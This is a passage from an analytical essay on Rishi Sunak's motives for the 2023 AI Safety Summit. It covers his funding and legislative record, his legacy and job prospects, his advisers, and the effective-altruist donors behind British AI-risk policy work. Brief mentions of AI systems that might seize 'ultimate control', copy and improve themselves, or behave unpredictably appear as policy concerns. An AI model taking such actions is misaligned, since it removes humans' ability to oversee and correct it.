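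The evidence for the officials' doubts is a story Sunak himself told for laughs. He says they worried about whether they could "pull this thing off", which is different from thinking the risk imaginary. Their worry was reasonable. Before the summit, the Institute for Government, a think tank, called it "a bold and risky political move" that would not help Sunak's legacy if he turned out to have over-reacted. His stature was also in doubt because he was near the end of his term. After the summit, Matthew Gill wrote in the think tank's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) that important guests had confirmed very late, and that other countries had "humoured" Britain's ambitions as much as embraced them. A failed summit would have embarrassed Sunak personally, because he had made it so much his own.

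Sunak spent much less on AI safety than his speech to the Royal Society suggested. He said Britain had invested £100 million in its Taskforce, "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The government had announced that sum in April, when the Taskforce's job was to build British capability, so much of the safety funding was existing money given a new purpose. In the same speech he promised another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in medicine, and mentioned nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.

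Sunak also spent no parliamentary time on an AI safety law. After the summit, Quartz noted that some people wanted governments to go further and faster, and that Britain had no plans for specific legislation. But in 2024 his government took the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act through Parliament. The Act gave the competition regulator power to impose rules of conduct on the most powerful technology companies, and ACOBA thought it could damage Microsoft's business. This shows that Sunak could accept a law the industry disliked, though the comparison is not quite fair because competition lawyers had a much better idea of what they were regulating.

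Sunak could have been sincere even though his policy cost little. He had said that the extreme risks were uncertain, unlikely and poorly understood, and a person who believes that should probably fund better information before anything else. A testing team and an international scientific report are good ways to get it. But his choices are evidence against the stronger claim that he had become convinced of a serious chance of extinction within a few years. Someone with that belief would have wanted the power to stop a dangerous model, or at least to see it without asking the company's permission.

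### Legacy

Sunak had political reasons to want a cause. By the time of the summit his party was about 18 points behind in the polls, and he had become Prime Minister without winning a general election. "He's zeroed in on it as his legacy moment. This is his climate change," a former government adviser told Titcomb in September 2023. On this reading, Sunak expected to lose the next election and wanted to be remembered for something other than the end of fourteen years of Conservative government.

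The comparison with climate change was badly timed, because Sunak had just delayed several of Britain's climate policies. Al Gore, the former US vice president, called the decision "shocking and really disappointing". In the Evening Standard's *Green U-turns may sink Sunak bid for AI legacy* (2023), Simon Hunt wrote that Sunak's chances of winning the election looked slim and that he should pin his hopes of a legacy on an agreement at the summit. But one person due to attend had asked Hunt why other countries should trust British promises on AI when Britain was going back on its green pledges less than two years after hosting a climate summit. If Sunak was carefully planning his legacy, it was a strange time to annoy the summit's guests.

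The legacy explanation has considerable support, though. Gill thought the effort showed "a PM with one eye on his legacy" and that voters would hardly notice the summit. If he was right about voters, Sunak can't have expected to win many votes from it, which makes a concern for his legacy more plausible. In his closing speech at Bletchley, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" and ended by hoping that it had left "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity" to future generations. He was talking about humanity's legacy, but his choice of word suggests that he was probably thinking of his own too.

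Wanting a legacy doesn't explain why Sunak chose AI. He had been far behind in the polls since he took office, so he would have wanted a legacy in January 2023 as much as in June, and he had other causes available, including teaching maths to everyone up to 18. A prime minister who wants to be remembered tends to pick a cause he thinks will matter, so wanting a legacy would have strengthened an existing interest in AI, and both explanations can be true. The legacy motive also explains the summit better than the Taskforce, whose work was technical, partly secret and unlikely to offer many photo opportunities.

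His interest did outlast the summit. ACOBA's list shows that he discussed AI safety with OpenAI on 8 April 2024, and Britain's approach to the safety of AI models with Andreessen Horowitz the same day. On 1 May, three weeks before he called the election that he lost, he had a "wide-ranging discussion" of AI with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

### The Musk interview and the search for a job

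On the evening of 2 November, after the summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk before an audience of business people at Lancaster House in London. Musk predicted that AI would make work optional and that people would have AI friends. Sunak didn't challenge him. When Sunak asked whether he had been right to invite China, Musk congratulated him and said the summit would be "pointless" without Chinese participation. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) reported that Musk also thought the summit would "go down in history as being very important". Sunak said he wanted to "transpose" Silicon Valley's culture to Britain and that people should be "comfortable" with failure. The Independent reported that critics called Sunak "out of touch".

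Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential" and wondered whether a prime minister who sought an entrepreneur's approval on the entrepreneur's own social network was devaluing his office. Others thought it looked like a job interview. Shortly before the two men sat down, James Moore's Independent column *When Rishi met Elon* (2023) had described Sunak as "clamouring" for a big role in technology after Downing Street. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had set a precedent by becoming a senior executive at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Gill also mentioned Clegg, and suggested that Sunak might be thinking about his own future too.

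The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* was hostile to Sunak but said this theory "doesn't quite pass the smell test". It argued that looking too keen in public puts employers off, and that Musk was too erratic to return a favour and so controversial that other technology bosses might not want one of his fans. Its simpler explanation was that Sunak had met his idol and was enjoying himself.

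A more careful version of the theory that Sunak wanted a job in tech would leave out Musk and say that Sunak avoided regulating AI companies because he hoped to work with them one day. But ministers had chosen light regulation in July 2022, before he became Prime Minister, so he only had to leave the policy alone. The theory also has to explain why he hired people to test those companies' products, though he might have thought this would make him look like a serious person in the field.

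### Anthropic and Microsoft

Sunak left office in July 2024 and stayed in Parliament. In the autumn of 2025 he became a part-time senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. He told ACOBA that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, and that his background in finance and technology, rather than his time in office, made the role "a natural fit". This explanation is hard to accept entirely, because thousands of people have a Stanford MBA and some years in finance, and AI companies don't ask them for their views on geopolitics.

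ACOBA's two letters about Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft come closest to an official finding on his motives. The committee called him "the driving force" behind the summit and acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting companies like Anthropic. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic job, and reached a similar view about Microsoft. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to either company. The committee was still concerned that a former prime minister might appear to offer "unfair access and influence", particularly while companies were lobbying hard over AI regulation.

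It therefore set the same conditions for both posts. Sunak could never use privileged information from his time in government. For two years after leaving office he was also not to:

- lobby the British government for the companies, or use his contacts there to help them;
- advise them on bids or contracts relating to the government's work;
- start any contact with the government on their behalf;
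- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his work as Prime Minister.

Since ACOBA dates his departure to July 2024, the two-year limits ran out in July 2026.

Anthropic and Microsoft pay Sunak well, but he told ACOBA that the money from both jobs would go to the Richmond Project, a charity that he and his wife set up. Anthropic pays him 3,547 shares over a year for about 70 hours of work. The shares were worth £373,000 when the contract began, or more than £5,000 an hour, according to the register of members' interests published by UK Parliament (2026). Microsoft pays him £741,735 for about 96 hours, according to UK Parliament's later entry.

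His other earnings make these sums look less like a reward for the summit. The website TheyWorkForYou, which republishes the register, shows that the bank Goldman Sachs paid nearly £1.1 million for his first six months as an adviser, about as much as the two AI companies together for a year. That money also went to charity. He has received between £94,000 and £188,000 for single speeches. Former prime ministers can earn a great deal whether or not they have taken an interest in AI, so he did not need a summit to earn well after leaving office.

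The job Sunak took after leaving office is weak evidence of his motives, because almost any motive could have led to it. If he had been seeking it since 2023, he would have got it. If he cared about AI, he would have wanted to keep working on it, and the companies would have wanted a former leader who knew the subject. Even if he had only wanted a legacy, the summit would have made him famous in the industry and the offer would have followed. Showing that the prospect of a job influenced his policy would require evidence from before he left office, such as a private approach or a decision he could not justify in any other way. ACOBA reported no such evidence, but it relied on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it, so it was unlikely to discover a hope he had never voiced.

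### Sunak's recollections in 2026

Sunak now talks about AI more urgently than he did in office, and his urgency is mostly about jobs. In October 2023, LBC reported, he urged people to think of AI as a "co-pilot" at work. By 2026 he was less confident that new jobs would arrive in time. He told Francis Elliott in a House magazine interview, *Rishi Sunak On AI* (2026), that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while electricity took about 70 years. He also said that AI might disrupt so many occupations at once that displaced workers would have nowhere to go. He called "this time it's different" some of the most dangerous words in English, but said that a leader should not "just assume the best".

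"I wish I had done more on it," Sunak also told Elliott, adding that he should have spoken to the country more about the change that was coming. He said a prime minister can push only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system, and the whole country has to know what they are. By that standard, AI was never fully a personal priority. Officials and foreign governments knew that he cared about it, but his five pledges to voters did not mention it. His regret makes him more believable in one respect, since someone exaggerating his record would not usually complain that he had done too little. But the regret is mainly about preparing people for economic change, and it doesn't show that he had worried more about catastrophe in 2023 than he said at the time.

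Elliott said that Sunak is "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That is a little unfair given the ban on lobbying, but Sunak's employers do benefit from some of his opinions. On the Microsoft podcast, he defended Bletchley's approach as the "sweet spot" between keeping people safe and being so "heavy handed" that governments stopped innovation. He had said much the same in 2023, before either company paid him, so the jobs cannot be the source of this opinion, though they may make it harder for him to change it.

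Sunak also remembers the summit coming together more easily than it did. He recalled that von der Leyen was "very supportive from the beginning". But on 22 September 2023, less than six weeks before the summit, a European Union spokesperson told Reuters that the bloc was still "reflecting on potential EU participation" (Coulter, 2023, *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says*). Von der Leyen may have encouraged him privately while her officials hesitated. Even so, anyone relying only on Sunak's account would probably give too much of the credit to his phone calls.

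## The advisers around Downing Street

On the Tools and Weapons podcast, Sunak praised a "sherpa team" that "hustled" its way round the world's capitals and AI companies before the summit. A sherpa is a leader's personal representative who negotiates a summit in advance. Sunak did not mention anyone on his staff talking to him about AI risk before he met the company heads on 24 May 2023. But by then some people in and around No 10 had known about the companies' worries for months or even years. Other advisers took their jobs only after Sunak had announced the summit, so they were not the reason he wanted one.

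### Dominic Cummings's recruits

Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit, became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019. He wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in No 10, when few people had heard of the company, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). That article is a critical account of AI's spread through the British state and draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. Cummings thought the government slow and short of technical knowledge, and in January 2020 he advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to help change it. He also wanted a new data science team, led by the technologist Laura Gilbert, to inform ministers directly instead of going through their officials.

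James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had just finished his PhD and had never had an office job, was one of the first to join. In the Statecraft interview *How to Build the British ARPA*, he said he started on 15 April 2020, during the first COVID lockdown. He was a special adviser in the Policy Unit, a group of six or seven people who each advise the Prime Minister on one subject, and he believed he was its first adviser on science and technology.

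Phillips spent much of his first year on the pandemic, and one episode shows how a technical argument could reach a prime minister. From April he argued that quick, less accurate tests for everyone would do more good than very accurate tests for a few people. Officials followed international advice and insisted on the accurate tests, and for three months he could find nobody able to change the policy. In July Cummings asked him to write out the case. Phillips wrote 20 pages in a Sunday afternoon, and Cummings then called a meeting of senior scientists, who agreed with the argument. Phillips thought the people in charge had not known enough to judge it, and he later said much the same about AI.

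In the Spectator article *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) wrote that his team in No 10 had often talked to researchers at AI companies. He said the researchers believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was admitting in public, and some were frightened because their systems behaved in ways they could not understand or predict. He gave this as the reason the Taskforce was about to host a summit at Bletchley Park.

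If he meant that those conversations led to the summit, he was claiming too much. He left government in 2022, and the white paper that followed gave extreme risk less attention than the 2021 strategy, published while he was still there. He may have contributed to the strategy's passage on non-aligned AGI, but there is no evidence that he did. He also had worries besides extinction. According to Dunn, he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could reflect someone else's politics, and one of them asked him what AI was.

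### Henry de Zoete and the White House warning

Henry de Zoete has a better claim to have influenced Sunak. He was a special adviser at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and then digital director of Vote Leave. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he worked closely with Cummings in both jobs. In 2018 he co-founded Look After My Bills, which automatically moved customers to cheaper energy deals. One of its backers was Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor that Sam Altman then ran, and Dunn reports that de Zoete and Altman had worked together in Silicon Valley. De Zoete had also sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020, so he already knew how Whitehall worked when he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

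Dunn describes de Zoete as thrilled by the technology but worried about its power. When he arrived in No 10, he went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service. He told Case that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had just warned at the White House that even they could not fully explain how their models behaved or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

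The date of this conversation is uncertain. Dunn puts de Zoete's arrival in 2022, but the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, dates his AI job to 2023. The later date fits the best-known visit of this kind, on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. If de Zoete meant that visit, the briefing he arranged was probably the Downing Street meeting less than three weeks later.

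There may also have been an earlier, quieter visit. Dunn tells the story before describing a meeting in early 2023, possibly the OpenAI demonstration of 13 February, at which Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice. If the visit did come first, de Zoete had been raising the subject for months, and the calm tone of the white paper suggests that he had had little effect.

If the later date is right, Dunn's story may explain why accounts of the 24 May meeting conflict. Sunak remembers the company heads coming to warn him, while TIME reports that he surprised them by asking about the risks. If an adviser had invited the companies to repeat a warning they had already given in Washington, both sides would have come ready to discuss it, and each could honestly remember raising it first. But then the company heads' surprise would be hard to explain. The explanation also depends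 on one journalist's account, written three years later, although Case, one of the two people in the conversation, spoke to Dunn on the record for the article.

If the story is right, de Zoete only had to put the people who built the technology in front of ministers, and did not need to win the argument himself. Others reached ministers on their own. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Dunn reports, Geoffrey Hinton warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence. Officials had been imagining chatbots that launched nuclear weapons, but Hinton was more worried about AI's power to persuade people. He reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and "no one thinks he's superintelligent".

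### Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses and invests in them. He was also the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research. Phillips had helped to create ARIA under Cummings, and he told Statecraft that Clifford still sometimes asked him for advice.

In March 2023, five days before the white paper, Clifford argued on a podcast that the government should have intervened over DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 (Warnock, 2023, *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*). He was talking about Britain's place in the industry. Dunn makes the same complaint, which is about who owns the technology.

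Clifford helped to design the Taskforce that spring, according to a 2024 profile in TIME. Its model was the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that bought Britain's COVID vaccines. TIME describes the new body as one that would lead research on AI safety, but the government did not present it that way in April. Clifford may have wanted it to work on safety from the beginning, or TIME may equally have attributed the Taskforce's later purpose to its original design.

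Clifford explained his views on safety more clearly in a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London, which press coverage dates to June 2023. He encouraged anyone in the audience who cared about AI safety to "join or be seconded into government", because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He said that most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that most of his listeners knew, but cautioned that playing up apocalyptic risks did not usually persuade policymakers. He also predicted "pretty good overlap" between the interests of ARIA's new programme directors and some effective altruist causes. A government spokesperson later said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

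Clifford gave this advice openly at a conference, and any experienced lobbyist would have said the same, though a suspicious listener could take it as advice to hide the movement's real beliefs. His remark about policymakers is more useful as evidence. He knew both groups well, and around the time Sunak's policy was changing, he thought most people in government had never heard the safety community's arguments. So the community cannot have won over Whitehall as a whole by then, though it may have reached a few people near the top.

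Clifford knew those arguments. He visited Beijing before the summit, and in a March 2024 interview with ChinaTalk he said the risks people there wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's website. These included AI systems copying and improving themselves, and AI helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He did not know how much of this the Chinese had taken from Western discussions.

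On 10 August, the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* named Clifford as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. By then Sunak had been promising a summit for two months. Clifford told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for ten weeks and then spent two weeks handing over, which fits an August start. He gave Sunak much of the credit for what happened in 2023, citing Sunak's "belief that there was a limited window of time to act". Sunak was still Prime Minister when Clifford said this, so Clifford was probably being polite to some extent, but he was not claiming the idea for himself.

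Clifford also had business ties to one of the men he was negotiating with. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Clifford took a sabbatical from the company to work on the summit. No evidence has emerged that he treated Google DeepMind leniently, but a government that wanted someone on good terms with the heads of AI companies was always likely to face this kind of conflict of interest.

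### Jonathan Black

The other representative, Jonathan Black, came from the diplomatic side of government. He had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and the G20 and a Deputy National Security Adviser, and in August 2023 he held a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The announcement of his appointment listed this experience but no previous work on AI. His known contribution was negotiating with other countries and some of the AI companies, in formal talks that he and Clifford began in September.

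The government called Clifford one of the only people from the private sector to have held such a diplomatic post, while Black was a more conventional choice. Sunak wanted the companies at the summit as well as world leaders, so it made sense to have one sherpa who knew the companies and another who knew how governments agree on a text.

### The Blair and Hague report

On 13 June 2023 the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a joint report on AI that called for the Taskforce to report directly to the Prime Minister. Five days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the Taskforce with that reporting line. Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote the text. One of them was a former No 10 adviser, and he appears to have got what he wanted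 within a week.

Much of the argument resembles what Phillips had said about the pandemic. People in the AI industry had "privately warned of major risks", but the government's usual advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT was headline news. Blair and Hague thought this was because the state relied on universities and other established institutions, while most expertise in the newest AI was inside companies. They wanted to dissolve the AI Council, an advisory committee, and create a joint No 10 and DSIT team.

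Much of the report is about growth, public services and computing power rather than catastrophe. Its list of risks starts with technical faults such as bias and ends with the possibility that AI systems smarter than people could seize "ultimate control". Its main safety proposal is Sentinel, a national laboratory to research and test AI, which would become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually of an international one.

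The report came out on 13 June, five days before Hogarth's appointment was announced, which left very little time for its recommendations to change the appointment. According to the government's notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth had already agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. He and the government had probably begun negotiating before 13 June. The idea of a direct line to the Prime Minister was also older than the report. Kate Bingham had reported directly to Johnson as head of the Vaccine Taskforce, and Clifford had helped to design the AI Taskforce on that model. Sunak had also announced the summit and the agreement on access to models before the report came out.

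Phillips and his co-authors could have made the suggestion privately while they were writing. They had the contacts to do it, and an earlier Blair and Hague report, in February, had asked for science advisers to be regularly "in the room" with the Prime Minister. But shared sources are a more likely explanation. Phillips had been in No 10 during the pandemic, when the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded and much of the ordinary government machinery struggled. Many people who had seen this would have come up with the same plan for AI: a small team led by an outsider with direct access to the Prime Minister.

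The government's response to the expensive recommendations also suggests that the report had limited influence. Blair and Hague wanted new money on the scale of HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, but the Taskforce's budget stayed at £100 million. The AI Safety Institute later did some of the testing they had wanted Sentinel to do, but it had no regulator to advise. Sunak took up the parts of the report that fitted what he was already doing.

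### Before and after 24 May

These dates show who could have spoken to Sunak about AI as part of their job before he met the company heads:

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| James Phillips | Special adviser on science and technology, No 10 | April 2020 to 2022 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Policy adviser, DSIT and its predecessor | Two years to August 2024 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | October 2022 to July 2024 |
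| Henry de Zoete | Prime Minister's adviser on AI | 2023 (2022 in Dunn's account) to July 2024 |
| Matt Clifford | Helped to design the Taskforce | Spring 2023 |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce | Appointed 18 June 2023 |
| Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black | Representatives for the summit | Appointed 10 August 2023 |

Booth-Smith had advised Sunak since his time at the Treasury. As chief of staff he worked to get ministers behind "a limited number of outcomes", according to the Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, so AI could hardly have become a priority without his help. But neither Dunn nor Sunak credits him with raising it. Rajkumar worked for DSIT, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind the summit and a founder of the institute. His role is some evidence against the idea that No 10 had to push a reluctant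 department.

De Zoete is the adviser most likely to have helped change Sunak's mind, because he is the only one with a documented action that concerned risk, involved the companies and may have come before the meeting. But Sunak was already talking about guardrails on 18 May. Unless de Zoete started work some time before that, he was encouraging a prime minister who had begun to change his mind on his own.

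Sunak appointed Hogarth and Black because he had already changed his mind. By the time he chose Hogarth, who had written an article about "god-like AI", to run the Taskforce, he had decided that safety mattered. He had also decided to hold a summit before he hired Black, a former G7 sherpa. Clifford, by contrast, was already advising on the Taskforce in the spring, when the policy was still open, and became a sherpa two months after the main decision.

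Cummings's old network probably influenced the form of the policy more than the fear behind it. Phillips and de Zoete had worked with him, and Clifford chaired the agency he had demanded as a condition of joining Johnson's government. Cummings wanted technical experts close to ministers, with fewer officials in between. The Taskforce fits that description well, but so would a similar taskforce on another technology.

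The advisers were not simply passing on what the technology industry wanted. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the government's focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI." Anthropic, by contrast, employed Booth-Smith as head of external affairs and Clifford as head of international affairs by 2026, and Sunak was one of its advisers. De Zoete returned to government under Labour in March 2026. In August he became director of the AI Security Institute, which he had helped to set up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

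## The influence of organisations devoted to catastrophic risk

Long before Sunak met the heads of the AI companies, a few organisations in Oxford, Cambridge and London were writing papers on how a government might deal with dangerous AI. Many of their staff knew one another, and a handful of donors paid for much of the work. In the autumn of 2023, two investigations argued that this circle had gained too much power over British policy. The donors' records confirm many of the details, but most of the documented contacts with government came after June, by which time Sunak had announced the summit and the government had appointed Hogarth.

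### Effective altruism and its donors

Effective altruism (EA), a movement whose followers use calculation to decide how to do the most good, developed among philosophers in Oxford around 2010. Many followers give to malaria charities or campaign against factory farming. Some also believe that future people matter as much as people alive today, so even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction would do a great deal of good. People with this view were funding research on AI risk years before ChatGPT was released.

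EA encourages people both to do useful work themselves and to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The researchers who advised the British government had mostly chosen to do the work themselves. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (October 2023) describes EA as centred on earning to give. The most famous person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a New York jury convicted of fraud on the day Sunak's summit ended.

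The donors that matter most in the British case are Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel rates the applicants and the donors decide how much to trust each panellist. The fund has no formal connection with EA, though it supports many of the same organisations.

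The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London think tank that commented on the white paper, advises the government on AI, biological threats and how to manage extreme risks. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from Tallinn's fund by June 2022. It also received over £1 million from a private foundation.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Oxford University and became independent in 2021. It studies AI policy and trains people to work on it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* names Open Philanthropy as its largest funder to date. That year, GovAI spent $3.9 million and operated legally under Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects.

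Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. His fund has also given money to the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that published the extinction statement.

The table below shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for organisations that advised the British government or worked with its Taskforce. The figures come from the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), a list from 2022, its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and a final list from 2023. A dash means the list for that round has no such grant.

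| Organisation | Late 2021 | Early 2022 | Early 2023 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | $885,000 | $908,000 | – | $1,573,000 |
| GovAI | $591,000 | – | $315,000 | $5,000 |
| Alignment Research Center (testing team) | – | – | $3,247,000 | – |
| Redwood Research | – | $1,274,000 | $1,098,000 | – |
| Collective Intelligence Project | – | – | $300,000 | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | $22,000 | $909,000 |

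About half of CLTR's funding in late 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter that March. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) records a grant to CLTR of £4 million over three years, awarded in August 2024, after Sunak had left office. That grant cannot have paid for any lobbying in 2023, though Tallinn's earlier grants could have.

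### The two investigations

Laurie Clarke made the best-known case against this network in a Politico article of 14 September 2023, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, which set out the ties between effective altruism and the people and organisations advising the government. The AI Now Institute later cited the article to support its complaint that existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms.

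A month later The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, examined the members of the Taskforce. Its report, which Byline Times published in a shorter version, attributes the summit's agenda to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

The report's best example is Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. He left in 2021 and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. In 2023 he joined the Taskforce, and his organisation became one of its partners. The Citizens also looked at the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Christiano was then working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

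Open Philanthropy had disclosed these relationships on its page about the grant. The relationships still gave the public good reason to ask how the Taskforce managed conflicts of interest, because these people were going to help the state examine OpenAI's products. Byline Times reported that DSIT would not explain how its normal rules applied to members other than Hogarth, or clarify whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

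The claim about David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who was one of the Taskforce's two expert researchers, is less fair. Byline Times reported that he "personally" received about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The Citizens itemised this as $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants, $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $10,000 from another EA fund. The total is right, but "personally" is misleading. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's record, *David Krueger* (2021), its $200,000 was for computing equipment for his research group, which had fewer than two graphics processors per member. Open Philanthropy lists Krueger as a grantee alongside academics at Stanford, Columbia, MIT and other universities.

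Academics do not personally keep the money they win for their laboratories, but it can affect what they study and whom they want to please. The full report by The Citizens says only that Krueger received "significant funding", which is accurate.

The connection with FTX is also weaker than it sounds. Titcomb reported in the Telegraph that FTX had awarded grants to three of the Taskforce's six partner organisations. But the Alignment Research Center had returned the money, Redwood Research had never received it, and the Collective Intelligence Project was unsure whether it could spend it. Bankman-Fried's fortune probably had little effect on their work for Britain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more relevant, since it recommended over $4.6 million for the same three organisations in the first half of 2023.

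### The replies

The government answered the charge only by saying that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. According to Titcomb, people close to the Taskforce brushed off Clarke's article, and one source joked of effective altruists that "they're not effective or altruists". Neither reply addresses the grants or the partnerships.

An AI researcher gave Titcomb a better defence, saying that effective altruists had been the only people thinking about the subject until 2023 and had been doing so for ten years. This is an exaggeration. Stuart Russell, who became a leading computer scientist without any help from effective altruism, had been writing about the control of AI for years, and the House of Lords committee had discussed superintelligence in 2018, though it dismissed the idea. But the claim is roughly true of testing models for dangerous abilities, which was the speciality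 the government needed most.

Hogarth recalled in a 2024 progress report from the AI Safety Institute that DSIT had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Anyone building a testing team before November would have had to recruit from a very small field, much of it funded by EA donors. This makes a count of EA connections hard to interpret. A government that had never heard of EA might have hired some of the same people, but those people were available and interested in this kind of work partly because Tallinn and Moskovitz had been funding it.

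Open Philanthropy answered a similar charge in the United States two years later, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was attacking groups that warn about AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI could speed up science and economic growth but posed "some unprecedented risks", a view that leaders across the political spectrum shared. The foundation said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks, and it did not deny trying to influence policy. It is not improper for a foundation to do this openly, as environmental and anti-poverty charities regularly do, but the main source of outside advice on this new subject got its money from very few donors.

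The Citizens also treated EA and the technology companies as a single lobby. The two do have connections. Anne le Roux, a member of GovAI's founding team, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and other GovAI alumni have gone to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But at least one former fellow joined the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the emphasis on existential risk.

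Technology companies and the AI safety community also wanted different laws. In 2024 much of the technology industry fought a Californian bill that would have required documentation and reviews for the largest models, a campaign that the AI Now Institute itself describes, while many people in the safety community supported the bill. Sunak's refusal to legislate in 2023 suited the companies better than the safety community.

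### Papers and briefings

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had been lobbying the government for two years by the time Sunak became worried. CLTR's *Our Work* lists the report *Future Proof* on 1 June 2021, evidence to a government review of computing power in August 2022, proposals on AI policy that September, and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI that November. In March 2023 CLTR responded to the foreign and security update in which the government announced the Taskforce.

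Some of this work may have influenced government policy. *Future Proof* came out less than four months before the National AI Strategy, which included a passage on non-aligned AGI. Jess Whittlestone, later CLTR's head of AI policy, lists the AI chapter of *Future Proof* among her publications. CLTR gave its evidence on computing power seven months before the white paper suggested that the government might track how much developers use. The timing is consistent with officials borrowing ideas from CLTR, although they could have found the same ideas in academic papers or in conversation with the companies.

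Even so, two years of reports and submissions had got the safety community a paragraph or two in each document. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, argued that the change in 2023 was in the world rather than in the lobbying. This is a good argument, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton's resignation were new. If CLTR was making much the same case from 2021 to 2023, its lobbying cannot by itself explain why the Prime Minister suddenly became interested in the spring of 2023.

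Even if Belfield is right, the earlier work could still have been useful, because newly alarmed ministers need something to do and tend to use whatever proposals are ready. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its annual report that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the importance of AI but were still unsure how to respond, and that concrete proposals were scarce. He thought GovAI had "been preparing for years" for this moment. Garfinkel was writing partly for donors, so he had a reason to make his organisation sound important, but his description fits what happened in Britain, where the alarm came before most of the detailed advice.

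The most important piece of advice was probably *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper of July 2023 by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors. They included Whittlestone and people from universities and AI companies. The paper applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable models that could become dangerous to public safety, and gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with them:

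- A model can develop dangerous abilities that its makers did not expect.
- Once a model is in use, it is hard to stop people from misusing it.
- It is also hard to stop its abilities from spreading, for example when others copy the model or obtain its weights.

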